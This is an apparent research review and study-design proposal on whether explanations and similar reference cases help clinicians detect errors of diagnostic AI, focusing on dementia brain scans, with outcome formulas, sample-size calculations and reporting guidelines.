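Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from a biased AI. In a randomised survey by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased AI advice with explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and cites this as evidence that transparency can backfire. But biased advice can mislead people without any explanation, so the drop doesn't show that the explanations did harm. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) draws the safer conclusion that standard explanations failed to prevent the drop.

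*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations of medical images and found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. Well-matched reference cases shown beside a wrong dementia diagnosis could likewise mislead clinicians into accepting it.

Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI has misled them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. They felt somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

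There is some evidence that explanations can help clinicians' confidence reflect whether the AI is right. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, measured how clinicians' confidence changed after they saw the AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Both differences are in the desired direction, but the standard errors were too large to be sure that the explanations had an effect.

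Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging, and four of them linked explanations with greater trust, which is an improvement only if that trust is warranted. In another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 11 of 57 studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of those 11 still found over-reliance or a related bias. Clinicians may also not be judging the reasons they see. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, when clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust was barely higher if they also agreed on the reasons (correlation 0.087).

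Experience seems to offer some protection against relying too readily on the AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations of skin diagnoses made lay people more likely to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted 66% of the AI recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior residents.

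But resisting an AI that is usually right is also risky. When the AI contradicted clinicians in the ear study, those who accepted its diagnosis were right 96% of the time, while those who rejected it were right only 32% of the time. Overall, with AI support, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. A display that made them more suspicious of every answer would have reduced both the corrections and the new errors.

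### Examples and features in the laboratory

Laboratory studies can show in more detail how people use examples. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified short biographies with an AI's help. Feature-based explanations showed how much each piece of information had contributed to the AI's prediction. Example-based explanations showed two similar people from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

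Example-based explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong predictions, while feature-based explanations increased it. People who used examples also did better than people alone or the AI alone. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which reanalyses the human results as a benchmark for language models, reports that examples gave the best accuracy on both tasks. With feature-based explanations, people were less accurate than with no AI on the income task, but more accurate on the biography task.

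One reason may be that the examples could show people when the AI had been wrong about someone very similar, which gave them a specific reason to doubt its new prediction. The reports that *VisTA* and *REMEMBER* describe give each past patient's diagnosis but not what the AI would have predicted for that patient. Including the prediction would add one line per case. However, an AI is usually right about images it was trained on, so developers would have to get each prediction from a version of the system that was not trained on that patient's images.

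The evidence from other laboratories is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples were worse than feature-based explanations at helping people rely on the AI appropriately. They also cite other studies in which examples helped people notice errors. These studies used different tasks and kinds of example. Chen and colleagues' own participants were few, highly educated and mostly familiar with machine learning, so they may have been unusually alert to the AI's faults.

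### Whether checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld's theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) could explain much of this disagreement. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

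The condition can be written as a formula. Let s be the time it takes to solve a case unaided, c the time it takes to check the AI's answer, and f the share of answers that fail the check. A person who checks everything and solves only the failures spends c + fs per case, which saves time only if:

c < (1 − f) × s

If solving a case takes 10 minutes and 20% of answers fail the check, so that those cases still have to be solved, checking saves time only if it takes less than 8 minutes. In Tschandl and colleagues' study, readers needed 5.6 seconds to diagnose a lesion unaided and 16.5 seconds to use the similar images. Ignoring the images would have been quicker even if every answer had passed the check, and readers increasingly ignored them. Retrieval did save time in lung CT, possibly because reading a scan takes minutes and searching a textbook takes even longer.

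Fok and Weld support the theory with 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, no explanation clearly led to this result. People working with the AI did outperform both in three of those tasks, including one that used similar images, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence.

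Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were known, which weakens this evidence. Chen and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with their theory. Seeing two similar people can't verify a third person's income, yet it helped participants outperform the AI. Fok and Weld allow for partial verification and for explanations that reveal an obvious fault. These exceptions could cover this case, but they also make the theory harder to test.

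*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists were more accurate when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning step by step than when it gave a list of five possible diagnoses or a single answer. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. A radiologist can check each step against the image, but detailed reasoning may also be more persuasive, which would raise accuracy whenever the AI was right.

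Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether the reference cases determined the AI's answer, because a person who can verify the answer doesn't need to know how the AI reached it. This is true of the maze but less true of dementia, where nobody can verify the diagnosis from a few similar scans. The doctor has to rely partly on the system's judgement, so it matters how the system reached it.

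Another of Fok and Weld's examples is closer to diagnosis. A maze has three exits, and an AI picks one as the nearest. Drawing the route to that exit doesn't help people check the answer much, because the other routes might be shorter. Fok and Weld predict that showing the best route to each exit would help. This supports showing the closest case for each plausible diagnosis, if there are fewer pictures to compare than in the skin study.

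A good check doesn't help if people skip it. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people weighed the effort of examining an explanation against accepting the AI's answer. Designers can force people to engage, for example by slowing them down. This reduces over-reliance, but people like these systems less.

### What carries over to dementia

Over-reliance probably also occurs in dementia diagnosis. Studies found it with skin lesions, chest X-rays and autism assessments, among specialists as well as beginners, and there is no obvious reason why dementia specialists would avoid it. The benefits of similar cases are less likely to extend to dementia, because they depend on how easily a clinician can compare two images.

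A skin lesion is localised and fits in one photograph, so a reader can quickly see its colour and border and look for the same features in another photograph. White matter hyperintensities are somewhat similar, since a reader can roughly compare their extent in two patients. Diffuse atrophy is much harder to compare because it is a matter of degree, it affects many slices, and how much is normal depends on the patient's age. The same hippocampus can also look larger or smaller if the slice position changes slightly. To compare a patient properly with three reference cases, a radiologist would have to scroll through four aligned scans, which could easily take longer than grading the patient's atrophy directly.

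In diffuse lung disease, a small patch of lung can have a recognizable texture, such as the honeycomb pattern of scarring, so a radiologist can search for similar cases by drawing a box around it. A small patch of a shrunken brain has no comparable texture. The fetal ultrasound study is probably a better guide to neurodegenerative disease, because those clinicians also had to judge gradual changes in the head from an image and normally relied on measurements. Similar image parts helped some of them and confused others.

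An explanation can also let clinicians check a finding without letting them check the diagnosis. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions on cancer scans but not the logic behind the overall stage. Similarly, confirming that a hippocampus has shrunk doesn't establish the cause.

Reaching a dementia diagnosis can take several appointments and tests, so even a ten-minute check could be worthwhile. Similar scans alone can't provide that check, but they could help clinicians choose the next test.

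Clinicians also learn when to distrust an AI by discovering its mistakes. A throat culture or skin biopsy can show that a diagnosis was wrong within days. A dementia specialist may wait years for the patient's symptoms to show this, and may never find out without a biomarker test or an autopsy.

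## How to test whether reference cases help clinicians catch errors

To test whether reference cases help dementia specialists catch an AI's errors, researchers would have to show the specialists some diagnoses known to be wrong, with and without the cases. They would also have to separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the AI's answer.

### Five conditions

Clinicians would diagnose patients from a brain scan and a short clinical history under five conditions.

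| Condition | What the clinician gets besides the scan and history |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Diagnosis alone | The AI's diagnosis and its percentage |
| Similar cases | The diagnosis and the three most similar reference cases |
| Random cases | The diagnosis and three randomly chosen cases with the same labels as the similar ones |
| Competing cases | The diagnosis and the most similar case for each of three plausible diseases |

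The three displays with cases should give the same images and details for each case, so that clinicians have the same amount to read.

Earlier work has used or recommended parts of this design. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared no AI, recommendations alone, and recommendations with explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a baseline without explanations and, in studies that compare several kinds of explanation, a second baseline with something like random explanations.

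| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone and no AI | The effect of the AI's answer |
| Similar cases and diagnosis alone | The effect of adding the cases, for whatever reason |
| Similar cases and random cases | The effect of the cases' similarity to the patient |
| Random cases and diagnosis alone | The effect of seeing any patients with those labels |
| Competing cases and similar cases | The effect of showing the alternatives |

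Comparing clinicians' performance when they see the AI's answer and similar cases with their performance without AI would mix the effect of the cases with that of the answer. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* acknowledges this limitation in its own comparisons.

The random cases serve as a placebo, because people may accept an answer more readily when it comes with anything that looks like a reason. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a request if it came with a justification, even a meaningless one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a placebo to test written explanations of a model's predictions. Accuracy was 47.9% with the real explanations, 45.8% with explanations written for a different prediction (the placebo), and 45.0% with none, but these differences were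 not significant. Average confidence was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81, respectively. Without the placebo, readers might have attributed the higher confidence to the content of the explanations.

A random Alzheimer's case could still help by reminding the clinician what the disease looks like. If random cases worked as well as similar ones, a hospital could stop searching for similar cases and show a few well-documented examples of each disease.

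Clinicians who see the same patient under more than one condition might remember the case. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that studies often leave at least a month between readings of the same case, so five conditions would take at least four months. A quicker design would divide 100 patients into five sets of 20 and have each clinician read each set under a different condition. If the researchers vary which condition goes with which set from clinician to clinician, in rotation, every patient appears equally often in every condition, so a few unusually difficult patients can't make one condition look worse than another.

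The order of the conditions also matters, because a clinician who has just used the competing cases may keep considering alternatives once they are removed. *Fool Me Once?*, which gave 85 clinical participants 20 cases per condition, randomized the order of the conditions and told participants that each one used a different AI. A dementia study could do the same.

### Which errors to include

The AI should be wrong about 20 of the 100 patients. Each set of 20 patients would include four of these errors, one of each kind in the table.

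| Kind of error | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing cases | A patient with vascular dementia has a small hippocampus, and so do all three retrieved Alzheimer's patients | Extensive white matter hyperintensities (WMH) |
| Mislabelled case | The closest match is labelled "Alzheimer's disease", but an autopsy later found only LATE | The evidence behind the label |
| Missing disease | The patient has corticobasal degeneration, and the collection has no such case | Low similarity scores, or movement problems in the history |
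| Scanner match | The retrieved scans come from the patient's scanner but show a different pattern of atrophy | Comparing the atrophy by eye |

The AI's wrong diagnosis would stay the same in every condition, and only the cases beside it would change. Similar cases might help clinicians notice a scanner match but make them more confident in a wrong diagnosis when the cases have that same diagnosis. The average could then show no effect even though the display helped with some errors and did harm with others. The researchers should therefore report each kind of error separately, although the estimates would be imprecise. With 25 clinicians, each kind of error would have 25 readings per condition. If clinicians corrected 10 of the 25, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate would run from about 23% to 59%.

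Researchers could use an AI's real mistakes or simulated ones. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) used simulated output because the images a real system gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right. Rotating the sets of cases between displays removes most of this problem when comparing displays, since each display is then shown with the same errors. Real mistakes are preferable here because the reference cases shown with them would be the ones the system actually retrieves.

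To find enough errors, researchers would have to run the system on many patients with known diagnoses and then work out why it was wrong. If the system seems to have matched scans because they came from the same scanner, the researchers could exclude that scanner's scans and check whether the diagnosis changes. For a mislabelled case, they could restore the original wrong label that a hospital has since corrected.

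### Establishing the right diagnosis

The study should use biomarkers or an autopsy to establish each patient's diagnosis. An expert panel could make the same mistake as the AI and the clinicians, and the study would then count that mistake as correct.

Amyloid and tau tests can't rule out a second disease, so an autopsy is much better for errors involving vascular dementia or LATE. Researchers should set a maximum time between the scan and death, because the brain may change a lot in the last years of life.

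Before the study starts, the researchers should decide how to score answers for patients with more than one disease. If a patient has both Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body disease and the AI names only Alzheimer's, its answer is incomplete rather than wrong. The study should include some patients like this in addition to the 100 and analyse their results separately. It should also allow clinicians to name more than one disease.

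### What to measure

Clinicians would give a diagnosis and a confidence rating before they see the AI's output, and again afterwards. Those in the no-AI condition would also answer twice, because some people correct themselves when they look again. This two-step procedure is common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people judge when to rely on an AI, and 20 of them used more than one step. However, 20 of the 22 tested novices rather than experts.

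The three main outcomes are:

error detection rate = AI errors that the final answer corrects / all AI errors

wrong rejection rate = correct AI answers that the clinician replaces with a wrong one / all correct AI answers

overall accuracy = correct final answers / all patients

Suppose the AI diagnoses Alzheimer's disease in a patient with vascular dementia, and the clinician changes the diagnosis to frontotemporal dementia. The clinician has noticed the error but not corrected it. Researchers should count such answers separately, because doubt alone may lead a clinician to order another test.

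The no-AI condition provides a baseline for the error detection rate. If clinicians without the AI correctly diagnose 12 of the 20 patients the AI misdiagnoses, and clinicians who see its answer correctly diagnose only 8, the AI has misled them about some of these patients. A display that raised the number from 8 to 12 would only bring clinicians back to the baseline.

Two other measures use the clinician's first answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which come from Schemmer and colleagues:

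relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that become right after correct AI advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct AI advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers that stay right after wrong AI advice / all right first answers followed by wrong AI advice

Neither measure covers patients whom both the clinician and the AI get wrong at first. A clinician might initially diagnose Alzheimer's disease, see that the AI agrees, and then change the diagnosis after noticing how closely the scan resembles a vascular case. Prompting this kind of correction is one of the most valuable things a reference case could do. The error detection rate should be the main outcome because it counts these corrections, whereas relative self-reliance doesn't.

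The first-answer measures can help explain a result. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they listed only features. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The two comparisons use different baselines, but together they suggest that examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

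A single combined score could hide such a pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the explanations did not help them catch errors.

The software should record the time spent on each patient and whether the clinician opened the reference cases. If clinicians spend no longer on the AI's wrong answers than on its right ones, they probably haven't noticed anything unusual.

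Confidence ratings should run from 0% to 100% so that the researchers can check their calibration:

calibration gap = average confidence − share of final answers that are correct

If clinicians are 90% confident on average and right 60% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points. This gap is worth calculating separately for cases the AI got wrong, because a display that makes clinicians less sure of a wrong diagnosis could be useful even if they don't change it.

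A gap of zero can be misleading, since too much confidence in some answers can cancel out too little in others. The Brier score avoids this by scoring each answer before averaging:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so the researchers should report it alongside the gap.

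### When catching more errors lowers accuracy

Suppose clinicians diagnose 100 patients, and the AI is wrong about 20 of them.

| | Diagnosis alone | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct AI answers wrongly rejected, out of 80 | 5 | 10 |
| Correct AI answers kept, out of 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Correct final diagnoses, out of 100 | 83 | 82 |

The cases raise the error detection rate from 40% to 60%, but they also raise the wrong rejection rate from 6.25% to 12.5%. Because the AI gives four times as many correct answers as errors, the extra wrong rejections outnumber the extra corrections, and overall accuracy falls by one percentage point.

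The result depends on how accurate the AI is:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × (change in error detection rate) − a × (change in wrong rejection rate)

Here a is the AI's accuracy. If clinicians behaved in the same way with a better or worse AI, the same cases would have these effects:

| AI's accuracy | Change in overall accuracy with similar cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | +6.9 points |
| 70% | +1.6 points |
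| 80% | −1.0 point |
| 90% | −3.6 points |

The cases improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. A study in which half of the AI's answers were wrong could report a large benefit from a display that would lower accuracy in a clinic where the AI is right more often than that 76%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting both rates and recalculating overall accuracy for the AI's usual error rate.

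The display with 82 correct diagnoses might still be better. Many doctors would prefer it if one of the four extra corrections spared a patient with Lewy body dementia a dangerous antipsychotic, and the five extra rejections led only to blood tests that corrected the diagnosis. The researchers should decide how to weigh such outcomes before they know the results.

### How many readings the study needs

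To detect a rise in the error detection rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of readings of AI errors needed in each condition is about:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 40% to 60%:

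n = (1.39 + 0.58)² / 0.2² ≈ 97

If the AI is wrong about one patient in ten, clinicians have to read about 970 scans per condition to encounter 97 errors, or 4,850 scans for all five conditions. If it is wrong about one in five, 485 scans per condition are enough. At that rate, 25 clinicians each reading 100 patients' scans would produce 2,500 readings, including 100 of AI errors in each condition.

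Without similar cases, clinicians might catch fewer than 40% of the AI's errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed a finding. A lower starting point would make little difference to the number of readings needed, since detecting a rise from 25% to 45% would take about 90 per condition. The size of the improvement matters much more, because detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 390. The difference between similar and random cases could easily be that small, and a study with 100 readings per condition of cases the AI got wrong would probably be too small to detect it.

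The formula also assumes that the readings are independent. In practice, a sceptical clinician may catch most of the errors and a trusting one hardly any. If a separate group of clinicians used each display, the researchers would have to multiply the number of readings by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of AI errors each clinician reads, and ρ is the correlation between readings by the same clinician. If each clinician reads 20 errors and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the study needs about 280 readings of errors per condition. That would take 15 clinicians per condition, or 75 in total.

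The rotated design needs fewer clinicians because it compares each one's results across all five conditions. But the study uses the same 20 errors throughout, so the result might depend on those particular patients. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe software for planning studies with many readers and cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* quotes their advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are to apply to other readers and cases, but four would be far too few for this study.

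A study with 2,500 readings would be large for brain imaging. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had 360 readings, from nine readers who each read 20 cases twice. But the mammography study had 17 radiologists and 500 cases. At ten minutes per patient, each clinician in the dementia study would need almost 17 hours. If that is too long, the researchers could drop the no-AI condition, because the clinicians' first answers provide much of the same information. They could also leave the competing cases for a later study.

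### Adding errors without losing realism

Including a higher proportion of AI errors reduces the number of readings needed, but the study also needs enough correct answers to detect whether the cases make clinicians reject more of them. If half of the AI's answers were wrong, 194 readings per condition would include 97 errors and 97 correct answers. Detecting a rise from 6.25% to 12.5% in the rate at which clinicians reject correct answers takes about 340 such answers, so the study could find the benefit of the cases and miss the harm. With one error in five, 485 readings per condition would include 97 errors and 388 correct answers, which is enough to look for both.

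Even one error in five may be more than clinicians would see in practice, and people behave differently when errors are rare. Matzen and colleagues asked online participants to find a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated AI that was right between 50% and 95% of the time. When the AI was very accurate, participants were less likely to notice its mistakes. The task was much simpler than reading a brain scan, but radiologists have a similar problem with rare diseases. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers slipped test cases into a breast-screening practice's normal work. With those cases included, about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than in a laboratory set where cancer was much more common.

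A reader study in which 20% of the AI's diagnoses are wrong would therefore probably overestimate how many errors clinicians catch in a clinic. The comparison between displays might still hold if the bias affected them all equally. But if errors were rare, clinicians might stop opening the reference cases, and any advantage of similar cases would disappear.

Researchers could make the study more realistic by first letting clinicians get used to a reliable AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which the AI's first 10 suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice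 because the AI was simulated. Researchers could also have some clinicians read sets with fewer errors, to see whether the error detection rate falls.

Papers differ on how much to tell participants about the cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends that image readers not know how common the abnormality is in the study. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* told its image readers that about half of the cases were malignant, so that wrong expectations wouldn't affect their judgments. For the dementia study, it seems reasonable to disclose the mix of diseases but not the number of AI errors, because clinicians who expected 20 errors would look for them.

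### Why a trial has to follow

Participants in a reader study know that their mistakes won't harm anyone. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, lists the lack of real legal, financial, ethical and psychological consequences as its most important limitation. A doctor in a clinic might check the reference cases more carefully because a patient depends on the answer, or might skip them because the next patient is waiting.

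Clinicians' behaviour can also change over months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians who received software warnings about possible mistakes with clinicians who did not. The share of visits in which the software's first check found a serious problem fell from 45% to 35% among those who received the warnings and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The clinicians who received warnings had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. Dementia specialists might similarly learn from reference cases, or they might lose interest in them, and a study lasting a few days would miss either change.

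Before a trial, the system should run on new patients at the clinic without showing its answers to the doctors. This would show how often it was wrong there and whether the errors resembled those in the reader study. The trial could then compare the diagnosis alone with the display that had worked best. Randomising clinics would be better than randomising patients, because a doctor who used reference cases for one patient might remember them when diagnosing the next.

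Every patient in the trial should have the same biomarker tests, whatever the doctor and the AI think. If doctors tested only the patients they were unsure about, nobody would find the errors they had accepted without question. Doctors would record their diagnosis before seeing the test results. Follow-up, and autopsies where possible, would help identify diseases that the tests can't detect. If the AI was wrong about one patient in ten, each group would need at least 970 patients, and probably many more because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

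### What reporting guidelines require

Several guidelines specify what researchers should report about medical AI, and different ones apply as a system moves from laboratory tests to trials.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it emphasizes where the data came from, how people labelled them, how the developers built the system and whether anyone evaluated it on outside data. This information would have answered many of the questions about MINDset and the public MRI dataset. For comparisons of assisted and unassisted reading, *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* points to QUADAS-C, a tool for judging the risk of bias. Its criteria include whether the researchers allocated cases fairly and whether readers knew the results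 of the other reading.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for small early studies, with or without a comparison group, in which the AI affects the care of real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Researchers should report how they presented the AI's output, how often users agreed with it, why users departed from it, and whether it changed their minds. They should also report significant errors and how users' performance changed with experience.

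DECIDE-AI has no item on whether users can interpret the output. Vasey and colleagues explain that some experts thought an output could be clinically valuable even if people could not interpret it, and that there was no accepted way to measure interpretability. They left out users' trust because it had no accepted measure either. The error detection rate does not depend on measuring either one, because researchers can calculate it from the final diagnoses without asking anyone how clear or trustworthy the explanation seemed.

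*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers must state which version of the algorithm they used, what it produced and how this contributed to decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the AI's errors, or justify not doing one. *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist, which now has 30 items. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plans researchers write before a trial, and is set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

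None of CONSORT-AI's items is specifically about explanations. Its glossary lists heat maps as a possible AI output, so researchers would presumably have to mention that their system displayed reference cases. They wouldn't have to report how the system chose the cases, what evidence supported the cases' labels, or whether the cases had influenced the diagnosis. Readers also couldn't tell from the algorithm's version whether a hospital had added cases to the collection.

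Researchers don't always report even the required items. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* reviewed 65 trials and found that the typical report included 90% of the required items, but many omitted the algorithm's version. Researchers stated that they had used the guideline for only 10 of the trials.

Clinicians' agreement with the AI, which DECIDE-AI requires researchers to report, isn't enough to show whether they catch its errors. In the worked example, agreement falls from 87 patients to 78 when clinicians see the reference cases, assuming that they never replace one wrong diagnosis with another. This happens because clinicians correct four more of the AI's errors but also reject five more of its correct diagnoses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, current standards don't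 require researchers to report whether clinicians and the AI are wrong about the same cases.

A study of reference cases should therefore report, for each condition, how many final diagnoses were right and wrong, with separate counts for patients the AI diagnosed correctly and patients it misdiagnosed. It should also publish the cases that clinicians saw beside each AI error, with the evidence for each case's label, so that other researchers can check the information the clinicians relied on.
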